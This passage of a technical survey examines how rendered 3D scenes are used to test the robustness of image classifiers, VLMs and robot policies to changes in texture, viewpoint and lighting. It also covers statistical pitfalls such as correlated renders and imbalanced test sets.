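Texture had the largest effect. Leclerc and colleagues covered eight objects in seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. On images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original texture, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% with every skin. The predicted class usually matched the skin rather than the object's shape. The pitcher was an exception, as the classifier most often called it a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs vary so much in pattern that the classifier had to learn their shape.

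They also made heat maps of the objects, colouring each point on the surface by the average accuracy over all the renders in which it was visible. A pass saved with each render records which surface point each pixel shows. On the mug, accuracy was lower when the inside was visible. This alone doesn't show that seeing the inside lowered accuracy, because the inside is visible only from above, and the unusual angle could be the cause.

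Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues suspected that an empty mug confused the classifier. To test this, they filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it only from viewpoints that show the inside. At each viewpoint, only the liquid changed. The classifier gave the same answer for all the liquids at 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. More water made "bucket" more likely, and more milk made "cup" or "pill bottle" more likely. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

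ResNet-18 dates from 2015, so these numbers are history, although the team did confirm some of the failures in a real room.

### Robustness and ordinary accuracy come apart

Bordes and colleagues ran a wider range of classifiers on PUG: ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them, averaged over all levels of each factor. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, and roll is a sideways tilt.

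| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 37.5 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 |

ViT-Base beat Swin on photographs but lost to it on every rendered factor. CLIP came last on photographs, but on renders it beat every model except Swin in most columns. Bordes and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the rendered factors across the 11 models they tested, though a sample that small can only reveal a strong correlation. The averages also don't show how much accuracy drops when a factor changes. ResNet-50 scored 27% on texture, which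 would be a drop of 3 points if it scored 30% on the same objects with their original textures, and a drop of 33 points if it scored 60%.

The full grid of PUG: Animals also lets researchers train a model on some combinations and test it on the rest. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the 64 backgrounds recognised 80% of the animals on the other 14, but did much worse when trained on only 30. Adding training images of a few of the animals on all the backgrounds lowered its accuracy on the remaining combinations, perhaps because it learned to associate those backgrounds with those animals. Doing the same with textures improved accuracy.

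PUG: SPAR is a set of 43,560 images used to test models that match images with captions, such as CLIP. These forerunners of today's VLMs pick the best-fitting caption instead of writing an answer. The tasks get harder in steps, from identifying the background, to identifying one animal, then two, then which one is on the left. If a model fails at the last step, the earlier steps show whether it had recognised the animals. Most models could identify the background. When they had to choose between "elephant on the left" and "elephant on the right", the ten models scored between 47% and 52%, and guessing gives 50%.

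Training CLIP on about 250,000 captioned renders hardly changed this result (49.8% before and 50.8% after), but it raised CLIP's average on ARO by 8 points. ARO is an older benchmark of relations and attributes made from photographs, and some of its questions can be answered without the picture, such as whether a horse is eating grass or the grass is eating a horse. In PUG: SPAR, both captions are equally plausible, so the model has to use the image.

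### Sweeps along a continuous axis

A test with five camera positions can show that a model fails from above, but not the angle at which it starts to fail. *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses video clips to find such points. In each clip, one property of an indoor scene changes gradually over about 300 frames while the rest stays the same. There are between 211 and 441 clips for each of five axes: how far a door or drawer is open, brightness, how much of the object is visible, zoom, and camera pitch. The paper tests three object detectors that accept any object name as input (GLIP, RAM and Grounding DINO) and three programs that outline objects. Accuracy on each axis is the average precision for the target object alone.

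Accuracy fell as doors, drawers and laptops opened, probably because training photographs mostly show such objects closed. It dropped steeply when less than half of the object was visible. Accuracy was highest at medium zoom, since a very close view cuts off the context and a distant one leaves too few pixels. The detectors also did better on views from above the object than on views from below. The researchers repeated the sweeps on a smaller set of real images and found the same trends.

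Varying a single factor can still change the image in several ways. Opening a cupboard door changes the cupboard's outline, reveals what is inside and may hide part of the room. The sweep shows that opening the door lowers the score, but not which of these effects is responsible.

A detector might miss an open cupboard because the picture contains too little information, or because it never learned what open cupboards look like. Another experiment by Ge and colleagues points to a lack of training. They rendered 12,500 images and trained a model to choose between five labels: open, closed, on top of, inside and under. On renders it had not seen, the model found 82% of the open cases and 98% of the closed ones. On 910 real images with new objects and rooms, averaged over the five labels, 86% of the model's answers for a label were right, and it found 82% of the cases. CLIP, which had no training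 for this task, reached 29% and 28%, not much above the 20% expected from guessing. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of training on renders than for a difference between the two models.

### Two studies from Bamberg

The Unreal Engine experiments have since moved on to newer models. Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, took the factorial route. The dataset has seven everyday classes, among them cups, desks and hammers, with four 3D models each. These appear in every combination of 8 backgrounds, 6 materials, 4 light colours, 8 camera positions and fog on or off:

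**28 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 86,016 images**

The best of eight classifiers, ConvNeXt-Large, got 37.5% right. On the 224 images with a front view, original materials, white light and no fog, it got 70.5%, so most of the loss comes from the changes and not from poor 3D models. ResNet-50 scored 13.1% and 36.6%. For ConvNeXt-Large, the averages for each factor apart from light colour range as follows:

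| Factor | Best level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | front, 61% | right side, 27% |
| Material | original, 49% | black-and-white checkerboard, 25% |
| Background | Sahara desert, 42% | slate quarry, 32% |
| Fog | on, 40% | off, 36% |

Fog helped all eight classifiers. Gutbier suspects that it hides the clutter behind the object, which fits the mug's results against empty skies. But the fog looked thicker in some scenes than in others, and in a few images it hid nearly everything.

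These averages, like the 66% in the made-up table, can conceal interactions. They do permit a rough check at one point, though. If the factors simply added up, the accuracy for the easiest settings would be the overall 37.5% plus the advantage of each setting over that average:

**37.5 + 23.5 (front) + 11.5 (original material) + 2.5 (white light) − 1.5 (no fog) = 73.5%**

The measured figure is 70.5%, so adding the two effects works well here. The same sum gives a prediction of 14.5% for a checkerboard object seen from the right. If the measured figure is much lower, the two changes make each other worse. Gutbier's averages don't show whether this happens, but the dataset lists the settings of every image, so anyone with the classifier's outputs can check.

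Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis from the same university, extended Gutbier's plugin and tested vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. The encoders included DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions. To classify a render, Leinberger mostly found the ImageNet photographs with the most similar numbers and took a vote among their labels.

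The main dataset uses three 3D models from each of 55 categories and varies one factor at a time, with 160 images per level. DINOv2-L, the large version of DINOv2, did best with 38.6%, compared with 81.1% on ImageNet's photographs. Many of its mistakes were within the right category, such as choosing office chair for a folding chair, and counting these as correct raises its score to 52.7%. ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% on photographs to 7.7%.

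Camera angle had the largest effect. DINOv2-L recognised 43.8% of objects from the front and 18.1% from directly above, and DINOv3-L fell from 44.4% to 21.9%. Leinberger points out that a chair, a table and a dishwasher look much alike from above. Part of the drop may therefore come from the images rather than the models, and testing people on the same images would show how much.

Changing the material moved DINOv2-L's score by up to 21.3 points, with glass the hardest. Changing the background moved it by 7.5 points, compared with 14.4 for a ResNet-50 using its own classification layer. This comparison doesn't establish that stronger encoders have largely overcome their dependence on background, because the scores are noisy. With 160 images and a score near 42%, the standard error is about 4 points. If the six backgrounds had no effect and each used its own set of objects, the best and worst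 would still differ by about 10 points on average. All the backgrounds share the same objects, which reduces this noise, but a 7.5-point spread is still weak evidence of a real effect. The 25.7-point difference between front and top is much harder to attribute to noise.

Leinberger's other dataset crosses two factors, with every object in nine colours of plastic from all five viewpoints. The choice of colour hardly mattered, since DINOv2-L's score varied by only 2.1 points between the nine. Whether plastic itself does any harm is less clear, because two comparisons in the thesis disagree. In one, DINOv2-L drops from 48.1% with original textures to about 31% in plastic. In the other, which goes viewpoint by viewpoint, the two are nearly equal:

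| DINOv2-L | Original texture | Plastic, average of the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| From above | 18.1% | 16.9% |

The 48.1% may come from the front view alone and the 31% from all five viewpoints, in which case the apparent effect of plastic is really an effect of viewpoint. From this table, the interaction is 16.9 − 45.2 − 18.1 + 43.8 = −2.6 points, so plastic makes the view from above only slightly worse, if at all. Leinberger concludes that the two changes don't add to each other's damage, but the simpler reading is that plastic did little damage to begin with.

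Leinberger also ran the encoders on PUG: ImageNet. DINOv3-L did best with 56.6%, and a ResNet-50 scored 24.4% by the same method. On ImageNet photographs they scored 83.3% and 77.5%, so the gap between them was about 6 points on photographs and 32 on renders.

Neither thesis covers VLMs that answer in text. Leinberger left them out because VLM results depend on the wording of the prompt. Many VLMs have an encoder of this kind as their first stage, so a weakness with views from above may carry over to them. The weakness may also shrink, because a VLM can reason about an odd view and usually learns from far more varied data. Finding out would require a sweep on the VLM itself.

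### How often the hard case occurs

A sweep can show that a factor changes the model's answer in the scenes the builder rendered, a causal finding that photographs from the internet rarely allow. But the builder decides how many images to render at each level of the factor, so the average score doesn't measure how often the model will fail in use.

The made-up table shows how much this matters. Expected accuracy in use is the accuracy in each cell multiplied by the share of real cases in that cell, summed over the cells:

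- With equal shares, as in the benchmark, the result is 77.5%.
- If only 1% of cases are mugs seen from above on a cluttered table, and the rest divide evenly among the other cells, it is 87.9%.
- For a robot whose camera looks down on a messy worktop, it is close to 45%.

All three follow from the same four measurements. To choose between them, someone has to count how many images of each kind appear in a sample of those the model will actually receive, and rendering more images of each kind doesn't help.

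### Why thousands of renders are not thousands of trials

Gutbier's 86,016 images show 28 objects, with 3,072 renders of each. Like the 1,440 images of the mug, these are not independent, since a classifier that doesn't recognise one of the hammers will probably miss it in most of its renders. The design effect measures how much information is lost because of this dependence.

Suppose the result for each render is 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) with variance σ², and the results for two renders of the same object have correlation ρ (rho). The sum of m results for one object has m variances and m × (m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

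**variance = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

For independent trials it would be σ² / m, so the term in square brackets is the factor by which the variance grows:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average, and it equals the number of images divided by the design effect. With m = 3,072 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3,071 × 0.1 = 308.1, so 86,016 images give about the same precision as 279 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around ConvNeXt-Large's 37.5% is then about ±5.7 points, compared with ±0.3 if all the images are treated as independent.

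A ρ of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between objects with a modest standard deviation of about 15 points. On Leinberger's main dataset, models averaged 64.5% for trash bins and 0.1% for cabinets, so the true ρ may well be higher. If ρ were 0.3, Gutbier's images would be equivalent to about 93 independent ones.

More renders of the same objects barely increase the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.1, 100 renders of each of the 28 objects (2,800 images) already give an effective sample size of 257, and the other 83,000 images add only 22. Those extra images do provide enough data in every combination of factors to look for interactions on these particular objects.

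Comparisons between levels are less affected. The front and side views show the same hammer, so if that hammer is hard to recognize, it lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. But objects react differently to the same change, and that variation doesn't cancel. Leclerc and colleagues found that turning a tennis ball hardly affected accuracy, while turning a drill affected it a great deal. A viewpoint effect measured on three drills is therefore a poor guide to the effect on balls, however many angles the builder renders. Resampling whole objects, as Yu and colleagues do for their edited models, also accounts for this variation.

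Backgrounds raise the same problem, because a model that performs poorly in one room will perform poorly on most objects there. Ge and colleagues' clips of doors and drawers being opened contain about 71,000 frames but come from 17 scenes.

For a fixed number of images, it is therefore better to render more objects fewer times each. With 724 objects and 122 renders of each, PUG: ImageNet has a design effect of 13.1 at ρ = 0.1, so its 88,328 images are equivalent to about 6,700 independent ones, 24 times as many as Gutbier's. The obstacle is usually a shortage of good 3D models. Bordes and colleagues bought some of theirs. Gutbier relied on free models, found five usable ones for only three of the seven classes, and used four per class.

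## Lighting changes

In Gutbier's grid, ConvNeXt-Large scored 2.5 points above its average under white light and 23.5 points above it from the front view. Classifiers therefore seem to handle a change of light much better than a change of camera angle. But recolouring a lamp is one of the mildest changes a scene builder can make to it. A lamp also has a position, a power and a size, and each affects the picture differently.

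### Moving the lamp

Suppose a distant lamp shines on the mug from 30 degrees off vertical, and the builder lowers it to 60 degrees without changing its power. The table is level, so θ in the matt formula B = C × I × cos θ is the lamp's angle off vertical, and the table gets darker:

**cos 60° / cos 30° = 0.500 / 0.866 = 0.58, a loss of 42%**

On a level table, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h × tan θ, so the shadow gets longer:

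**tan 60° / tan 30° = 1.732 / 0.577 = 3**

The shadow of a 10 cm mug grows from 5.8 to 17.3 cm. The side of the mug facing the lamp is vertical, so its angle of incidence is 90° − θ, and its brightness rises by 73%. If the mug and the table have the same colour, the table starts brighter than the mug and ends darker.

A brightness filter can't reproduce the effect of moving a lamp, because it multiplies every pixel by the same number. More elaborate filters also fail if they compute each new pixel from its old value alone. For example, with the lamp at 30 degrees from vertical, a spot on the table 10 cm behind a mug and another well off to the side both get full light and have the same pixel value. At 60 degrees, the spot behind the mug is in shadow and the other isn't, but the filter has to give both the same new value.

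Moving the lamp also moves the highlight on a shiny surface, which sits where the surface faces halfway between the lamp and the camera. If the lamp moves 30 degrees around a glossy ball, in the plane that contains the camera, the highlight shifts by 15 degrees.

### Changing its power, colour or size

If the scene has only one lamp, dimming it scales all the light in the picture by the same factor, including light that bounces between surfaces, so a brightness filter gives the right result. But image files store brightness nonlinearly, so halving the lamp's power only lowers a stored pixel value to about three quarters of its original value.

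Recolouring the only lamp scales red, green and blue separately, as a filter can, so a white mug under an orange lamp has the same pixel values as an orange mug under a white lamp. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) face this ambiguity in *Shedding Light*, where they try to recover a scene's lighting from a picture of a ball. They give up on estimating the light's intensity because a brighter lamp and a paler ball look the same. In a lighting test, the question "What colour is the mug?" has a definite answer only if the picture also shows something whose colour the viewer knows, such as a sheet of paper.

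When a scene has several lamps, dimming one changes only the surfaces its light reaches, and no filter on the finished picture can separate that light from the rest. Light from different lamps adds up, so the builder can render the scene once with each lamp alone and get any mixture of powers and colours from a weighted sum of those renders. The sum has to use the renderer's raw light values, before the program applies the brightness curve used to store the image.

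A larger lamp blurs the edges of shadows. For a lamp of width w at distance D above an object's edge, with the table a distance d below the edge, the blurred strip is this wide:

**w × d / D**

If the rim of the mug is 10 cm above the table and the lamp is 1 m above the rim, a 1 cm bulb blurs the edge of the mug's shadow by 1 mm and a 30 cm square panel blurs it by 3 cm. The panel also produces a larger, square highlight. The builder should keep the lamp's total power fixed while enlarging it, so that the test doesn't change brightness as well as size.

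An environment map replaces the lamps with an image of the light arriving from every direction, often a panoramic photograph. Shadows become faint or multiply, and a glazed mug reflects the surroundings in the map. Leclerc and colleagues' environments changed the light and the background together. To separate the two, the builder can light the mug with the map and render it against a plain backdrop, but the glaze then reflects a place that isn't in the rendered image.

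### Filters on finished pictures

Pixel filters are still the easiest way to test VLMs, since they need no 3D scene. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of filter, most at three strengths, for 133 settings in all. It tested 11 open-weight models on samples from two multiple-choice benchmarks. One of them, MMBench, depends heavily on the image. The nine models that answered directly, without reasoning first, averaged 88% on it with the pictures and about 41% without them.

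The strongest darkening filter multiplied brightness by 0.1. If the filter acts on stored values, as such filters usually do, this is like cutting the lamp's power to about a hundredth. The filter lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points on average, and the weaker settings did not lower it. A mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and the strongest enlargement filter lowered it by up to 34.

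The average loss is small, but answers changed in both directions. About 4.2% of the questions went from right to wrong in the dark images, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. Elsewhere the paper reports a loss of 4 points for the three Qwen models, which would still be small but can't be correct if only about 3% of their answers went from right to wrong.

The study includes no real change of viewpoint for comparison. Its nearest equivalents are filters that rotate, shear or stretch the flat picture or distort its perspective. Even at their strongest setting, each of these lowered MMBench scores by less than turning the picture upside down, which lowered them by 10.3 points. Mirroring the picture left to right lowered them by 6.9 points. Mirroring changes the correct answer to any question about left and right and makes text run backwards, so part of that drop doesn't reflect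 a weakness in the models.

This result is weak evidence about how models handle lighting changes. Uniform darkening leaves every edge and shadow in place, and a model could undo most of it by rescaling the pixel values.

### Relighting photographs

A more realistic edit requires information about the shape of the scene. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built 20 image corruptions, most of which use the scene's geometry. A depth map is enough for fog and out-of-focus blur, and a model can estimate one from the photograph if depth wasn't measured. This let them apply such effects to ordinary datasets like ImageNet.

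Their lighting edits need a full 3D mesh of the scene. A depth map covers only the surfaces the camera sees, so it would lack the back of a mug, for example, which also blocks light. They load the mesh into Blender, add one or more lamps, and compute the new lighting from the photograph's viewpoint. One version puts a flash at the camera, and another puts a lamp outside the camera's view, which casts shadows into the scene.

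Kar and colleagues checked their method in two ways. A model that predicts which way surfaces face made similar errors whether the corruptions used estimated or true depth (correlation 0.79, over three of the corruptions). Its errors were also similar when blur from Adobe After Effects, a professional program, replaced their focus blur (0.80). The second check doesn't cover lighting, which is harder to change than blur because the photograph's pixels already contain the shadows and highlights of the original light.

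Image editors that follow written instructions can now change a scene's lighting without a mesh. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) tests them on pairs of photographs with a lamp switched on and off. Because light adds up, subtracting one photograph from the other leaves only the lamp's contribution. When Qwen-Image-Edit had to switch the lamp off, it also altered a highlight on the wall and the shadows of some chairs, which came from other light in the room. Giroux and colleagues asked 16 generative models to paint a grey ball into photographs of indoor scenes, then measured the direction of the light on the ball. The models tended to light the ball from the front, and their error grew as the true light direction moved away from the front. Newer and larger models did no better than older ones. Some lighting variants made with an editor are likely to have wrong shadows.

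### Material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, combine such edits with real photographs. Their 7,183 examples concern scenes a robot might face, with questions about where things are, what state they are in and what to do next. They start from the rendering equation and sort visual difficulties by the part of the equation involved:

- material, such as transparent or mirror-like objects
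- viewpoint, such as odd angles or objects that are tiny or cut off
- lighting, meaning images that are too bright or too dark, overall or in part
- geometry, such as clutter, stacking or occlusion

They picked 2,927 examples from existing datasets, collected 1,660 from the internet or their own cameras, and made 2,596 with Qwen-Image-Edit and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They didn't re-render anything.

For the edited examples they could compare each image with its original. The Qwen3-VL models fell from 51.0% to 35.5%, and the Qwen3.6 models from 64.3% to 40.1%. InternVL3.5 lost only 0.1 points, but it had just 10.0% to begin with, so this isn't robustness. Wu and colleagues report these drops for all the edits together and not for lighting alone. For the full benchmark they give accuracy in each category, and averaging the categories equally gives the following:

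| Model | Material | Viewpoint | Lighting | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.2% | 62.2% | 61.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.2% | 53.4% | 53.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 45.8% | 49.6% | 47.7% | 36.5% |

Scores for lighting and viewpoint are about equal, but they come from different images and questions, so they don't measure how much either change lowers performance. The mix of questions has a large effect on these scores. GPT-5.5 got 80% on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations but 31% on locating a target, where a box counted as correct only if it matched the true box almost exactly. A category with more locating questions will therefore have a lower average regardless of the lighting. Wu and colleagues also capped answers at 64 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for reasoning, and stronger models have come out since.

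### Changing the light in the scene file

Re-rendering gives the cleanest comparison because the builder can change the lighting and nothing else. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, rendered rooms, varying the lighting, materials and viewpoint separately. A ResNet-18 trained under one set of lighting conditions recognised 85% of objects under unseen lighting. For unseen viewpoints the figure was 63%. Training on four sets instead of one, with the same number of images, raised these figures to 94% and 73%.

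A second version of the experiment used photographs, with changes of white balance (a recolouring of the whole image) standing in for new lighting. On these, the classifier started at 93% for lighting and 46% for viewpoint. This is what one would expect if recolouring were an easier test than re-rendering, but the result isn't proof, because the datasets differ.

The most detailed comparison comes from robotics. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten robot policies, which are models that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of an arm. The arm is simulated, and edits to the simulator's scene file change the lamp's diffuse colour, its direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. Turning shadows off isn't a lighting change in the ordinary sense, since a lamp that casts no shadows puts the scene in a corrupted state.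 *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) reuses these lighting variants to test other policies.

| Policy | Unchanged scene | New light | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 73.0% | 66.4% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Average of all ten | 90.6% | 61.0% | 28.5% |

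On average, the policies lost 30 points under new lighting and 62 with a new camera position, and all ten lost more from the camera change. Fei and colleagues found that a second camera on the robot's wrist partly explained why new lighting barely affected some policies. The first two rows of the table show the same policy with and without the wrist camera. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three policies that had the wrist camera still completed 43 to 67% of their tasks, but these policies completed almost none when both cameras were blacked out.

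The policies may also have coped with new lighting because they had memorised where to reach, which doesn't require good vision. They mostly failed when the target object was in a new position, and they carried on with the old task when the instruction named a different object. Their small loss under new light therefore doesn't prove that their vision is robust.

The camera weakness came largely from training. Fei and colleagues retrained one policy on more than 20,000 recorded movements in varied scenes, and its success rate with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new training positions differed from the test positions by only 5 degrees, which must have helped. Success under new lighting was already high, and it rose from 92.7% to 94.9%.

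The published benchmark also shows how much a single lighting score depends on its mix of light settings. Fei and colleagues removed variants that nearly every policy solved, then rebalanced the rest across the settings. Removing easy variants should lower scores, and scores for camera changes did fall for all ten policies. But scores for light changes rose for all ten, from 31.0% to 45.7% for Nora, probably because the four light settings differ in difficulty and the rebalancing changed their proportions. Reporting each setting separately avoids this problem.

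Light changes also combine badly with others. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and compared the results with a rule that multiplies the effects. If new light alone leaves 85.8% and a new camera position alone leaves 59.7%, out of an original 97.1%, the rule predicts

**85.8 × 59.7 / 97.1 = 52.8%**

for both together. Across the pairs they tested, success was consistently lower than the rule predicts.

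### Is a change of light smaller than a change of viewpoint?

In the re-rendered tests, lighting changes reduced model performance less than camera movements did. This ranking depends on the size of each change. LIBERO-Plus moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Degrees of camera movement and a change such as a red lamp have no common scale, so a test with smaller camera movements and harsher lighting could reverse the ranking.

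Kar and colleagues tried to put different corruptions on a common scale. They adjusted each one until the corrupted images' average similarity to the originals, on a standard score, matched that of images from an older set of filters. But pixel similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. Saxena and colleagues found that on MMBench, in 30% of cases, a stronger setting of the same filter reduced performance less than a weaker one. A better scale is the range of conditions in which the model will be used. For a kitchen robot, that means the lamps and windows of real kitchens and the possible heights of its camera.

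### When the light hides the answer

A model can also fail because the new lighting has removed information it needs. Suppose the body of the white mug has a brightness of 0.9, where 1.0 is the brightest value the image can hold, and the handle, which faces away from the lamp, has a brightness of 0.7. In an ordinary image file with 256 levels, these become about 243 and 218, which are easy to tell apart.

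- With the lamp at three times its power, both surfaces exceed 1.0, and both become 255. Where the handle overlaps the body, it has vanished.
- With the lamp at a hundredth of its power, they become about 24 and 20. The difference is still in the file, but a little grain from the renderer can bury it.

Most real cameras brighten a dark scene automatically, so a test with a dim lamp and fixed exposure shows the model pictures that few cameras would take. But automatic exposure can make other parts of the scene too bright. In the example with the lowered lamp, the table lost 42% of its brightness. A camera that brightens the whole picture 1.73 times restores the table, but the side of the mug ends up at three times its original brightness and may turn into a blank white patch. The builder should save the renderer's raw light values, choose an exposure rule and report it.

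Moving a lamp can also put the target in another object's shadow or place a highlight directly over the crack or label. In all these cases the scene file still gives the correct answer, but the image may no longer show enough to determine it.

### Checks before blaming the model

The builder can run some checks on every variant from the render passes alone, computing the share of the target's pixels that are pure black or pure white, how much of the target is in shadow, and how strongly it contrasts with its immediate surroundings. The builder should set limits on these values before running any model on the images. Real photographs need similar checks. Giroux and colleagues started with 1,015 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 flash directions, and discarded about 9% of the pictures because the test balls were overexposed, were too noisy or showed several strong highlights.

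People have to check whether the question can still be answered, because these measurements don't establish it. Wu and colleagues' annotators confirmed that each edited image showed the intended difficulty, that the question still made sense and that the answer was right. That is different from asking someone who has never seen the original image, because an annotator who already knows where a cup is will find it in a darkened image when a new viewer might not.

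A human baseline should therefore copy the model's conditions. People see the same image at the same resolution, with the same question and answer options, and each person sees only one variant from each scene family. Otherwise someone who has seen the mug in good light will remember the handle. What counts against the model is the part of its loss that people don't share:

**excess drop = model's drop − people's drop**

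If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and people's accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, the model's drop is 16 points larger. The builder can also keep only the images that people reliably answer correctly. On a yes-or-no question, five people who are guessing will all be right about 3% of the time, so requiring all five to be correct is a reasonable standard, but requiring only three is not.

Another VLM is a poor substitute for these people. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* reports that GPT Image 1.5 ranked first in most categories of a benchmark in which VLMs judge how plausible the lighting looks, but last when models were compared using measurements on real photographs.

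A loss can also come from chance. When the pictures got darker, Saxena and colleagues' models changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and a model may do the same when nothing about the scene has changed. The builder can measure this by rendering the original scene twice with different random seeds and counting how many answers differ. Only a loss clearly larger than that is evidence that the lighting had an effect.

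Accuracy gains after a repair need the same caution. When Wu and colleagues had Qwen-Image-Edit correct the difficult images, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 48.9%. This suggests that some of the difficult images still contained the information needed to answer, since an editor can guess at lost detail but can't recover it. But Qwen-Image-Edit had also made some of these images, and may be unusually good at reversing its own edits.

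## Matched pairs with a deliberately introduced error

A lighting test changes the picture but not the correct answer. In a matched pair with an introduced error, the two pictures are nearly the same, but the error in one of them changes the correct answer. If the model's answer also changes, the error is the reason, except for the few answers that change by chance between runs.

The builder can score such a test by image or by pair. Suppose the question is "Is anything wrong with this mug?", and a pair counts as solved only if the model is right about both mugs:

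| Model's behaviour | Images right | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Spots the fault in 60% of faulty mugs and never reports one in a sound mug | 80% | 60% |

The edit that introduces the error into a matched pair may also leave other traces, such as a faint edge around a retouched area. A model trained on thousands of these pairs can learn to detect the edge instead of the error, and scoring can't fix this.

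### Four kinds of error

The errors in these benchmarks differ in what a viewer has to know to notice them:

- A part is missing, misplaced or the wrong size. The viewer has to know what the object normally looks like.
- Someone has assembled the object wrongly from good parts. The viewer needs the instructions or a picture of the intended result, since a car without its front wheels is correct halfway through the job.
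- The scene is physically impossible, like a mug that hovers above the table. One image or video is enough, and the viewer needs only everyday physics.
- Two views of a room contradict each other. Each picture looks fine alone, so the viewer has to compare them.

### Ten impossible scenes

The benchmark of Esfahani and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers physical impossibility. For most of its ten violations they also name a cue that could betray the error to a model that knows no physics:

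| Violation | What is wrong | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shadow direction | The shadow falls where the lamp could not cast it | Edge of the copied shadow |
| Missing cast shadow | The object casts no shadow | Smoothing where the shadow was |
| Missing contact shadow | The dark line under the object is gone, but the larger shadow remains | Bright rim or halo |
| Shadow and shading disagree | One lamp lights the object and another casts its shadow | None named, but easy to confuse with a wrong shadow direction |
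| Floating object | There is a gap under the object | The gap or outline alone |
| Impossible occlusion | A farther object hides a nearer one | Line where the shapes cut into each other |
| Missing reflection | A mirror lacks an object it should show | Changed texture in the mirror |
| Wrong reflected object | The mirror shows a different object | The odd object alone |
| Wrong reflection angle | The reflection is out of place | Cut edge or shift |
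| Misplaced highlight | The highlight doesn't fit the lamp and camera | Broad change of colour or material |

The program makes some errors by changing the scene, for example by lifting the object, and others by compositing, which means copying pixels from one render into another. Compositing is useful for making a shadow that contradicts the shading, because a renderer computes both from the same lamp and moving the lamp changes them together. The program can render the scene again with the lamp elsewhere and copy only the shadow into the first picture. It copies the renderer's raw light values, but the copied area can still have a halo or a slight change of colour.

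Unlike the two mugs, the paired images can differ in more than the error. Reflection errors need a mirror wall and impossible occlusion needs two objects, so the program builds separate versions of the scene for some violations, each with its own error-free image for checking the edit. However, the test counts only one error-free image per scene family. If that image has no mirror, the presence of a mirror is itself a sign of an error. Counting the error-free image for each violation would remove this cue and the imbalance of ten faulty images to one error-free image.

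Esfahani and colleagues tested three small open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They trained each on 300 of the 500 scene families with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to an already trained model, and left the part that processes the image unchanged. They used another 50 families to choose the best version of each model, and the remaining 150 to form three test sets of 550 images each.

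### Why 90.9% can mean nothing

Each test set has 50 fault-free images and 500 faulty ones, so a program that always answers "faulty" gets 90.9% right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the fault-free images and its accuracy on the faulty ones, is 50%. The next table compares the two measures on the standard test set, which contains new scenes made the same way as the training scenes.

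| Model | Sound images right | Faulty images right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "faulty" | 0.0% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA before training | 2.0% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| LLaVA after training | 85.8% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen after training | 85.1% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 92.5% |
| InternVL after training | 83.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 91.2% |

Before training, LLaVA accepted only one of the 50 sound images, although its accuracy was 88.4%. Training raised its accuracy by 10 points and its balanced accuracy by 43.

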